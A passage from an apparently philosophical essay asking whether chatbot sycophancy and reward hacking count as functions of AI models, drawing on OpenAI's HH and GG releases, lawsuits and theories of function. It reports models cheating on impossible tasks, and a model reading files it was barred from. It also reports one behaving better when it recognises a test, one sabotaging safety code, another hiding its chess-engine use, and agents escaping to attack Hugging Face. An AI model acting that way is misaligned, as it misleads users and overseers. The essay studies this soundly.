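*Cox v. Sony* comes closer to pure retention. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept customers connected after receiving notices that they were sharing music illegally. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court later rejected one of their two theories of liability because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed copyright. This reasoning is very nearly the vanishing test. If the infringement had stopped, Cox would have earned just as much from those customers and would gladly have kept them.

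In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox on the other theory too. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. The record companies could prove this intent by showing that Cox had encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Showing that Cox knew about the infringement and kept supplying the service was not enough.

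These rulings concern when a business is liable for another person's wrongdoing, and courts have practical reasons to limit that liability. Otherwise an electricity company might be liable for any wrong its customers did using its power. The drug rule has practical aims too, since firms would have reason to avoid learning how doctors use their drugs if that knowledge alone created a new intended use. So lawyers' use of "intend" can't settle what the word means in a theory of function, and neither can the German rule about accepted deaths. But the rules about intended use are the part of the law closest to the question of what a product is for, and under them an effect doesn't become an intended use just because the seller knows about it and keeps selling the product.

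### Ratifying what a model does

Hilbert (2026) takes a broader view of intention in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describing an AI system's output as a composite of many people's intentions, which enter at five layers. Someone chooses the training objective, a developer selects data and trains the model, a company deploys it for a particular audience, and a user types a request. The last layer, which he calls "ratification and duty of care," covers what people do about the system's behaviour once it is in use. By then, he writes, the human intentions behind an output have been "ratified or corrected after the fact."

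This could be read as support for the idea that a developer who leaves flattery uncorrected has ratified it, and so intends it. But in his summary of responsibilities, Hilbert assigns the last layer to end users, consumers and operators, and places developers at the layers for the objective and the training. Elsewhere he is less restrictive, arguing that a strong duty of care after release becomes essential when competition pushes developers to test their models on the public, and that his framework could clarify each party's duty to monitor failures. A company that runs its own chatbot is both operator and developer, so it has duties at the last layer under either account.

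Ratification is a term from the law of agency. Suppose a clerk orders a van for his employer without permission. The employer finds out, says nothing and uses the van for deliveries. A court may well hold that she has ratified the order and must pay for it. It is reasonable to say she has adopted the clerk's act as her own, because she is using what he bought. If the clerk had instead painted the office door purple and she had never got round to repainting it, we wouldn't say she had adopted his act merely because she hadn't corrected it.

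"Ratified or corrected" doesn't cover that door. It also doesn't cover the lazy gardener or the gardener quoted £2,000, who have neither endorsed the pollen nor removed it. A developer with many faults to fix may likewise leave flattery uncorrected for months without endorsing it.

Hilbert can accept this, because his subject is who should pay for harm. He holds that it is enough for liability that people's intentional decisions made a *category* of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the specific output. One of his comparisons is with a cyberbullying court case, which he cites as establishing that parents must keep supervising a child after learning of the child's harmful behaviour online. Parents who ignore such a warning may be liable, but nobody would infer that they gave the child a computer for bullying.

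His comparison with dice makes the same point about training. The maker of a fair die chooses the possible results and their probabilities, but not the result of any roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row would do some damage, the maker knows that this will happen to a few out of every ten thousand or so customers who roll the die five times. The maker may owe them a warning, but producing such runs is still not what the die is for.

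Hilbert also quotes Anscombe's remark about intending the means to one's chosen end. The remark applies to flattery that a company plans to use to keep its customers, but not to every by-product that a company has failed to correct.

Some figures Hilbert reports are more useful for judging what a company has tolerated. On a safety test for emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90%, and GPT-5.4, a few months later, scored 77%. He concludes that such scores reflect business choices rather than unavoidable limits of the technology. The 90% suggests that a low score is avoidable, so a company that kept offering a model that scored 8% could no longer claim that nothing better was possible. But the scores alone don't show whether the company missed the fall to 77%, accepted it in exchange for some other improvement, or made the model more manipulative on purpose.

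### When tolerance becomes adoption

People sometimes adopt an effect that they used to tolerate or regard as a failure. Artiga mentions that Spencer Silver, whose adhesive made Post-it notes possible, was trying to develop a super-strong glue. The adhesive failed by that standard, but a weak grip is what the glue is for in a note that has to peel off a page without tearing it. A batch that stuck fast, which would have been a breakthrough for Silver, would now be defective.

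A similar reversal would be good evidence that a developer had adopted flattery. Before releasing an update, engineers usually run tests to check that nothing important has got worse. If those tests flag an increase in flattery, the company is treating it as a fault, but if they flag a decrease, somebody has decided that flattery is worth protecting. Other documents can provide similar evidence. A report that lists flattery among a model's known limitations shows that the company knew about it but did not officially consider it part of what the model was meant to do. A planning document that sets a target for agreeableness in order to encourage repeat visits suggests that it was.

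A manufacturer can complete its adoption of a use by marketing the product for it. Juvshik describes a figure-eight-shaped metal device that its manufacturer made for climbers to descend a rope. Climbers began using it for belaying, or controlling the rope that protects a partner. The manufacturer did not alter the device but eventually began to sell it for both purposes. Before then, it might have known about the belaying and regarded it as the climbers' own business. Once it advertised the device for belaying, climbers could fairly complain if it was no good for that.

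Companies seldom advertise flattery as such, so their slogans need careful interpretation. A company that promises a "supportive" assistant may mean patience and tact. It may also misunderstand why its product succeeds. Juvshik considers islanders who find a teapot on the beach, take it for a flowerpot and plant flowers in it. He denies that they have turned it into a flowerpot, because adopting a thing for a new purpose involves knowing that it was something else. Similarly, managers may boast that people love their chatbot's advice without realising that people mostly love being told they are right. These managers have not adopted flattery, because they have mistaken it for good advice.

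Prices can show how a seller regards an effect. A shop that takes £50 off a scratched table treats the scratches as damage, while a shop that charges £50 extra for a "distressed" table treats them as part of the design. If a company charged more for a version of its chatbot that differed only in being more flattering, it would struggle to argue that it merely tolerated the flattery. In practice, the versions would probably also differ in other ways, such as speed or running costs, and the higher price might reflect those differences.

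Refusing a fix that has no downside is the most telling evidence that an effect is part of what a product is for, but a company may refuse for other reasons. Engineers may doubt that the fix works, or worry that it will make the model curt. They may have frozen all changes before a major launch, or the proposal may sit unread in somebody's inbox, which is neglect. These explanations become less believable each time the company turns down a fix that other developers have used without trouble, but its reason for refusing is still what matters.

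The most likely reason is that the fix would not really be free. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering model, so a developer might say that it would like to remove the flattery but can't afford to lose the customers. The vanishing test shows how this differs from the case of the gardener who can't afford the contractor. If the plants stopped producing pollen by themselves, the gardener would get what he wanted without paying for it. If a chatbot stopped flattering people by itself, the company would save the engineers' time but still lose the customers. Those customers' fees are income from the flattery, not part of the cost of removing it. A company that keeps the flattery for the sake of those fees is relying on it as a means, even if it wishes that honest answers sold as well.

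## What AI developers knew and did

The argument's third premise is that developers knowingly accept sycophancy and reward hacking in their models. Whether this is true depends on what they knew when they released a model or decided to keep it.

### The release of "HH"

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

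The fullest outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update and gave the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety to small groups of users to compare. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The product team already treated the return rate as an important measure of success.

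OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the launch. One member told the reporters that HH had felt off, too eager to keep conversations going and over-the-top in its praise of users. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version.

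OpenAI and the reporters agree on most of this but differ on what the testers had noticed. OpenAI says sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The reporters write that "performance metrics won out over vibes" when the time came to decide.

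Both accounts could be true. A discussion on Slack may not count as an explicit flag in a formal review, and testers who disliked the gushing could have reported it as a problem of tone. The people who approved the launch may never have looked at the channel.

### Negligence or knowing acceptance

Suppose the people who approved HH had heard only that its manner seemed slightly off. They should have asked what was wrong, and OpenAI admits that it should have paid closer attention. But people can't be willing to tolerate an effect they don't expect. In that case, the approvers were negligent, and the third premise is false of the launch.

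If they did read the Slack channel and understand that HH flattered people, they knowingly accepted the flattery when they launched it, and the premise is true. They might still have misjudged how bad it would be. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) mentions a user who told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and whom the chatbot praised for speaking the truth so clearly. A manager who expected some excessive compliments accepted those, but may only have been careless about answers like that one.

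Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Such general warnings don't settle what the managers knew about this particular model, because a company can know the general risk and still fail to notice that its latest version flatters people more than the one before. But knowing the risk makes that failure harder to excuse, because it gave OpenAI a reason to test for flattery, and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

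The managers might also have launched HH *because* it flattered people. In trials, users preferred HH and came back to it more often, and flattery was probably part of the reason. If the managers knew this and relied on it, they were using flattery as a means, like the company that trains its chatbot to flatter so that people come back. But the reporters say that staff looked for the cause after the launch, when they examined the ingredients of HH and found that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. This suggests that the managers wanted return visits without knowing what caused them.

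OpenAI then withdrew a version that had brought users back more often than its rivals did. This is some evidence that it did not want flattery regardless of the consequences, but users were publicly mocking the model by then, so keeping it would have hurt the company too.

HH's sycophancy therefore falls between an effect the managers overlooked and one they accepted. Records of the launch decision could settle the matter. If they show that the managers who approved HH had read the complaints about sycophancy, those managers knowingly accepted it. If they show that the managers approved the launch because an analysis credited the return visits to flattery, flattery was part of the plan. Georgetown Law asks for such records, including who authorised the release and what internal messages show the company knew before 25 April.

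Even with complete records, there might be no simple answer to whether OpenAI as a company knew. The Model Behavior team could have known about the flattery while the people above them did not. For an intentionalist, the knowledge and aims of the people who decided on the release matter most, because the release carried out their plan. A tester who objected and was overruled did not accept the flattery on the company's behalf.

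### Going back to "GG"

The version that OpenAI restored is a better example of knowing acceptance. Staff called this late-March version GG. OpenAI described its responses as "more balanced," which was true in comparison with HH, but GG also flattered people. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back to an even older version, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

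If this report is accurate, the third premise is true of the decision to restore GG. OpenAI knew that GG flattered people and tolerated this because the model did other things well, but it did not restore GG for the flattery. If the flattery had disappeared and the gains in maths had remained, OpenAI would have had at least as much reason to keep GG. Its attitude resembles that of the drug company that regrets the drowsiness but judges the tablet worth selling.

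It is less clear how much OpenAI regretted the flattery. After the episode it worked on tests for sycophancy, and in August 2025 it introduced a new default model, GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The new model came more than three months after the episode, and hundreds of millions of people a day used the chatbot in the meantime. If an email showed that engineers had offered a less flattering model in May that was as good at maths as GG, and that managers had turned it down, that would suggest that OpenAI regretted the flattery only slightly, or that the flattery had been useful.

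OpenAI's attitude may have changed later that year. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that the company had reduced the serious mental health risks, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers also gained a choice of personalities, such as "candid" or "friendly." In the same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

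The 5% target gave staff a reason to value whatever brought people back, and by then they knew that flattery could do so. None of this proves that OpenAI set out to restore the flattery, since a chatbot can be friendly and still tell people that they are wrong. But if staff kept a version *because* its agreement with users raised the daily figures, they adopted flattery as a means to the target.

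### What Anthropic reports about cheating

There is less doubt about what developers know of reward hacking, because some of them measure it and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models and describe their tests and known problems. Instructions not to cheat, which had made little difference in METR's tests of 2025, had more effect on some of the models that followed. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which includes tests on tasks that a model cannot complete honestly. The card compares the new model with an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.6:

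| Type of task | Model | Cheating without a warning | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer's screen | Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer's screen | Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 in every comparison, and a warning roughly halved its cheating on the coding problems. On the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to.

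Customers should see much less cheating than this, since most of the tasks they set have honest solutions. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a figure more relevant to everyday use, reporting that a group of unwanted actions, some of which involved disabled checks, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. It describes these as attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue any goal of the model's own. The card also says that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

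Even a tiny rate of misconduct can make some cases virtually certain. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 10,000 and gives a million responses a day, its developer can expect about 100 cases a day, although nobody can predict which responses they will be. A company that releases a model knowing these figures accepts that some customers will get a bad result.

The third premise is therefore easier to establish for reward hacking than for HH's flattery. But the same documents are evidence that Anthropic regards cheating as a defect, because they show that the company measures how often its models cheat, compares them with earlier ones and tries instructions that might stop them. On the scale of attitudes, Anthropic is like the company that works to reduce the drowsiness its tablet causes and sells the tablet with whatever drowsiness is left.

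But published rates don't show how much a developer has sacrificed to lower them. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had delayed a release, or accepted a lower score on a popular coding test, to reduce cheating. A decision to leave a known loophole open to protect the model's published scores would be evidence of the opposite attitude.

Pre-release tests may also underestimate how much a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outside tester, put Fable 5.2, a released Anthropic model, in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat by taking a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

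Across the tester's wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 still cheated only about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Claude Opus 5.5. But if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developer can sincerely expect less cheating than customers will get. Once the developer knows this, it can no longer treat a good test result as a reason to expect good behaviour in use.

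Sometimes it isn't clear whether a model has cheated. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's model Astra that he was evaluating its ability to play chess. Astra used Stockfish, a powerful chess program, in all 20 attempts and never mentioned this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own thinking, and Astra did not use Stockfish in any of five further attempts.

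OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so a model that uses a chess program after a vague request may be doing what its developers want, though the silence about Stockfish is harder to excuse. A developer who accepts a measured rate of "hacking" may therefore be accepting both real failures and reasonable readings of unclear instructions. On Bamford's account of the design brief, only the failures count against the model, so we can't settle what counts as a hack without asking what the person who set the task wanted.

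### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a way to limit the damage from reward hacking that seems to go further than accepting the hacking. They trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as trying to sabotage code for safety research. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved much less in other ways.

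One explanation is that a model learns to disregard instructions in general when it cheats against them, but not when it cheats with permission. Suppose a child keeps drawing on the walls, and her parents can't watch her all day. If they tell her she may draw on the playroom wall, she will draw just as much, but she won't get used to disobeying them.

Whether such permission is tolerance depends on why the cheating continues. If developers know of a loophole and could easily close it, but give permission instead, they are tolerating the cheating it allows. But often they can't find every loophole in advance. The permission is then a precaution against cheating they have failed to prevent, much as a warning about drowsiness protects drivers from an effect the drug company could not remove.

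Permission alone doesn't make cheating an aim. The parents don't want a scribbled wall, and they wouldn't think their plan had failed if the child took up the piano instead. Likewise, the developers would be pleased if a model with permission to cheat solved every task honestly. They permit cheating in order to prevent something worse, and they can achieve that even if the model never cheats.

Requesting an effect is different from tolerating it. Suppose developers tell a model to exploit every loophole it can find so that they can repair their tests. They now want it to find loopholes and would be disappointed if it missed one. Cheating has become a means to better tests, but it still need not be a function of the model they later sell. Similarly, a bank may pay a burglar to try to break into its vault, and hope he finds any weakness, without building the vault to let burglars in.

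The harder case would be a company that permitted cheating in training and then stopped looking for loopholes because they were earning its models impressive scores. Evidence about what the company did after training would help. A company that regards the permission as a precaution has reason to keep repairing its tests and to check before release how often the model cheats without permission. If it abandoned both and advertised the scores, it would be hard to believe that it merely tolerated the cheating.

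### A chosen feature or a known defect

People who have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT often allege that the company chose to make the chatbot flatter them. Over several weeks, ChatGPT convinced one of them, Allan Brooks, that he had made a mathematical discovery that would break the internet's security. His lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI and Altman "designed ChatGPT to be addictive, deceptive and sycophantic" while knowing that some users would suffer depression and psychosis as a result.

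In this allegation, the lawyers claim that OpenAI chose the flattery, but only that it *knew* about the illness. Elsewhere in the complaint, they call Brooks's injuries the foreseeable consequence of a decision to cut safety testing and rush the product out. A company could have chosen flattery and then neglected to find out how it affected people. But the neglect isn't evidence of the choice, because we would also expect missing tests if OpenAI had overlooked the flattery by accident.

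Later plaintiffs have made similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) attributes the suicide of a GPT-4o user to "deliberate design decisions."

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) calls sycophancy "a design feature" and alleges that OpenAI created it to draw users into longer conversations, which supply training data and lead people to buy subscriptions. If so, OpenAI is like the company that sells the hay fever tablet's drowsiness as a night-time remedy. But Florida also alleges that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT carelessly, and calls the way the chatbot befriends teenagers reckless at best and wilful at worst. Recklessness would put OpenAI much lower on the scale.

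Much of Florida's evidence concerns what ChatGPT does. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no." It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages to him and flattered him in 91%. These figures are good evidence that ChatGPT flattered people, but not that anyone wanted it to.

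The complaint also describes sycophancy as a feature that OpenAI rolled out in 2025. Sharma and colleagues had measured it in chatbots two years earlier, so OpenAI may have made it worse in 2025 but did not invent it. The allegation about money is more useful to Florida because it supplies a motive. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks he needed a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one at once. To show that OpenAI acted on this motive, Florida would need evidence that staff saw a connection between flattery and sales and made decisions because of it.

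Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and that long passages are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and make them dependent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust.

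The states thus allege that flattery was a chosen feature. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they also allege that insiders' warnings should have made OpenAI aware of dangers that it then failed to reduce, which fits a known defect better. The states could win on their main charge without proving that anyone aimed at flattery. A seller who calls a ladder safe while knowing that its rungs are cracked misleads his customers, even if he wishes the rungs were sound.

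OpenAI's published replies have mostly concerned safeguards. After the October suits, it told the Associated Press that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It added that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that the chatbot reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. In reply to Florida's suit, OpenAI told Benzinga that it gives users a more protective version by default when it is not confident of their age. The company addressed intention in a 2025 statement, quoted by Georgetown Law, which said it was working to reduce ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior."

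Break reminders are some evidence against the claim that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking by any means. The average for teenagers is weaker evidence, because it can hide a small number of very heavy users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

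California has sued OpenAI over something else, and its complaint does not depend on a motive of this kind. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable." According to the state, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. If California is right, OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk of an attack, like the man at the fair who accepted the risk of hitting the stallholder's hand. The state does not suggest that OpenAI wanted the attack.

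Altman has come close to stating a general policy of accepting bad side effects. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology." Bird replied that the attorneys general refused to accept that. Altman's remark supports the third premise, at least if the bad things include flattery. It does not support the claim that OpenAI aims at the bad things, because he gives the benefits as the reason for accepting them.

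Other developers were also warned about sycophancy. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general expressed serious concerns to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, about sycophantic output from their models. A company that has read the letter can still dispute how much its own model flatters people, but it can't claim to be unaware of the possibility.

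Companies' internal records are the evidence most likely to distinguish a chosen feature from a known defect. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the subpoena demands records about sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively." The records would help OpenAI's case if they showed that managers had refused to release a version of ChatGPT because it flattered people, even though it had beaten its rivals on return visits, as HH did. Evidence that managers had rejected a more candid version after learning that people came back less often when the chatbot told them they were wrong would help the states.

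## Functions that do not depend on designers' intentions

OpenAI's internal records may show what its managers knew and wanted, but some philosophers think an artifact can have a function that nobody intended, accepted or even noticed. The argument's first premise is that intended effects are functions, which leaves open whether unintended effects can be functions too. So flattery could be a function of a chatbot even if the second premise is false.

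Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that it would take "magic or something like it" to transfer a maker's goals to an inanimate object. Eaton adds that many inventions began as accidents. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and Frank Epperson discovered the popsicle after leaving a fruit drink with a stick in it outside on a freezing night. In such cases, someone notices that an accidental feature is useful and makes more things with that feature. Eaton thinks this kind of selection is key to how all artifacts, including planned ones, get their functions.

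An intentionalist can answer both points. A ring can become a wedding ring without any change in the gold, so being *for* something may be a relation between an object and people, not something inside the object. And whoever made the second popsicle meant people to eat it. Flattery is a harder case, because training can strengthen it without anyone noticing.

### Functions that come from history

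Larry Wright's account of function, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) sets out in two parts, does not mention intentions. The function of X is Z if and only if:

- (a) X is there because it does Z, and
- (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Bamford illustrates this with a porcupine's spines. The spines protect the porcupine, and porcupines still have them because spines protected their ancestors. A laptop fan's hum meets condition (b) but not (a), since the fan hums but isn't there because it hums.

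The formula is so broad that if a hornet stays in a woodshed because it frightens the farmer, frightening him counts as its function. Ruth Millikan avoids this by requiring a history of copying. She calls a group of things copied from earlier things of the same sort a "reproductively established family." A hammer has the *direct* proper function of driving nails because earlier hammers drove nails well and people copied them for that reason. If an apprentice copied a hammer without knowing what it was for, the copy would still have this function.

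Beth Preston accepts direct functions, which come from how people have used and reproduced earlier things of a type, but rejects derived ones, which come from an inventor's intentions. On her account, the first can-opener had no proper function, even if it opened cans perfectly. It had only a "system function," the part it played in a larger system of storing and eating food. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that the first can-opener had no proper function.

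Bamford objects that people copy tools because of what they expect from them, not merely because the tools worked in the past. If a country were about to adopt the metric system, manufacturers might stop making carpenters' imperial rulers despite centuries of success. This is a good objection to treating a toolmaker's choices like natural selection, but it has less force for the training of AI models, where a program strengthens whatever scored well without any prediction about the future.

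### The model and the habit within it

OpenAI restored GG, a version of GPT-4o, in April 2025, apparently because it was good at maths, science and coding, and despite its flattery. If so, the flattery does not meet Wright's condition (a) and was not a function of GG.

But we can also apply the formula to the model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. Suppose agreeable answers scored slightly higher in training, which made the model more likely to give them. Then the habit exists because it produces agreement, and the agreement is a consequence of the habit. Producing agreement is therefore a function of the habit, even if it is not a function of the model.

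The developer's tolerance makes no difference to this result. Suppose three companies run the same training program on the same data and end up with identical models. Engineers at the first notice the flattery halfway through and tolerate it. Nobody at the second checks for it. Engineers at the third hate it but can't get rid of it before the release. The scores explain the flattery equally well at all three, so if it has a function at one company, it has the same function at the others.

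Wright's formula requires the habit to be there *because of* its effect, whereas people who tolerate an effect keep something *despite* it. The engineers at the first company could have removed the habit, so their tolerance helps to explain it, but that is not enough to satisfy the formula. The electricity supply also helps to explain the habit, because there would have been no model without electricity.

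On the same theory, a tolerated habit can also lack a function. In the models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning, in which a model learns to produce text that resembles its examples. If the examples contain flattery, the model may learn it because it is there, not because it pleases anyone. The stage of training that produced the flattery therefore matters a great deal here, though it mattered little to the argument from acceptance.

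Later training could still give such a habit a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists distinguish why a trait first spread from why it persists now. Feathers may have spread because they helped animals attract mates, and persisted because they were good for flying. Flattery might likewise come from the examples and persist because raters like it. To show this, researchers would need evidence that the habit would have faded if raters had not rewarded it, not just evidence that it survived.

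Reward hacking usually has a clearer history. If a coding model learns to copy test answers into its programs because this passes the tests, then on Wright's account the function of the copying is to pass the tests, even if everyone at the company objects to it.

However, a part can have a function that the whole does not share. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) mentions selfish genetic elements, which spread by making many copies of themselves, even though this often disrupts the genome. Selection explains why such an element is there, but it would be odd to say that an animal is for copying it. A coding model's cheating habit may be related to the model in much the same way. Fourie similarly observes that people can impose different ends on an AI system at different levels of its organisation, and that these ends may conflict.

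So the history of a habit does not establish the argument's conclusion that flattery and reward hacking are functions of *models*. Reasoning from that history also gives functions to habits that seem to have none. OpenAI's scoring favoured mentions of goblins, so by this reasoning the goblin habit was for mentioning goblins. Millikan might accept this, since she treats "proper function" as a theoretical term and not as an analysis of ordinary speech. But every habit that training rewards would then have a function, including the faults. A coding model that cheats is not working properly, even though its cheating habit is, and the question of what a model is for is about the model and not its habits.

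### Selection between whole models

Selection can also favour one complete model over another. Françoise Longy argues that a prototype can acquire a function by winning a test. In her example, a trigger called M12 wins a laboratory test of several car airbag triggers. Bamford replies that nobody would have tested M12 unless it was already meant to trigger airbags. He adds that the manufacturer might choose another prototype anyway, perhaps because it was cheaper to install.

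HH, the version that OpenAI released and then withdrew, supports Longy's view better than her own example does. If flattery helped HH win the trials with users, then HH was in service partly because it flattered people, whether or not the managers knew. That would satisfy Wright's condition (a). Bamford's first reply doesn't apply, because nobody had set out to test how well HH flattered.

Here a theory based on history conflicts with intentionalism, on which flattery was not a function of HH unless somebody was relying on it. But the result is only as reliable as Wright's formula, which also seems to give the hornet a function. HH itself lasted only a few days, so Millikan and Preston would ask whether anyone had copied earlier models because they flattered people.

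Flattery in later chatbots could meet Preston's definition if it helped explain why people used earlier chatbots and if that use led companies to make more of them. Her definition requires only that an effect contribute to the best explanation of that use, so flattery could qualify alongside writing and coding. But the claim needs market evidence, such as sales figures showing that companies abandoned candid chatbots and copied flattering ones.

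### Whether training copies anything

Another objection is that nothing in training resembles the copying of one hammer from another, because engineers repeatedly adjust a single set of numbers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that we can see a trained model's structure as encoding the functions that training selected it to perform, but also notes a "crucial disanalogy." Mutations in nature are random, whereas training adjusts a model's weights in whichever direction reduces its errors.

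The lack of randomness may not matter. If a dog breeder could order a gene for short legs instead of waiting for one to appear, she would still be breeding dogs for short legs. Besides, in reinforcement learning a model's answers do vary, partly at random, and training then reinforces the ones that score higher.

As for copying, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning and evolution have a deep formal connection. In a simple learning model, each possible response has a weight that determines how often the model produces it, and success increases the weight. We can treat these weights as the proportions of different types in a population, and the rewards as each type's reproductive success.

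Suppose 20% of the moths in a wood are dark, and each dark moth leaves 1.35 times as many offspring as a pale one. About 25% are dark in the next generation, and about 83% after ten generations. The earlier example of agreement growing over ten rounds of training uses the same figures and the same calculation, with answers in place of moths.

But two processes can follow the same equation and have little else in common. If I have two savings accounts with different interest rates, the share of my money in the higher-rate account also grows by this formula, but nobody thinks selection has given that account a function.

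A better reply for defenders of selection theories is to drop the requirement of copying. Brains acquire new concepts and immune systems develop new antibodies within a single lifetime. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frédéric Bouchard appeals to "differential persistence" to account for the functions of such things, much as Justin Garson appeals to retention. My savings accounts don't form a population in Garson's sense, because interest paid into one takes nothing from another. Possible answers to a prompt do compete. Their probabilities must add up to one, so a model that becomes more likely to agree becomes less likely to correct the user.

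This makes ways of answering reasonable candidates for Garson's kind of function, although a critic could say that a *possible* answer, unlike a connection between two brain cells, is not an individual that lasts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is also cautious, finding it less clear that language models undergo the relevant kind of selection than that they undergo something like learning. According to some leading theories, learning is enough to give a system's internal states meaning, but extending these theories to what an artifact is for would take a further argument.

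If a company deliberately trains its model for a new job, it is easier to say that the job is one of the model's functions. Grzankowski and colleagues think that Play-Doh became a toy but that WD-40 did not become a lubricant. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and its makers added colours and moulds to make it a better toy. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic formula to suit them.

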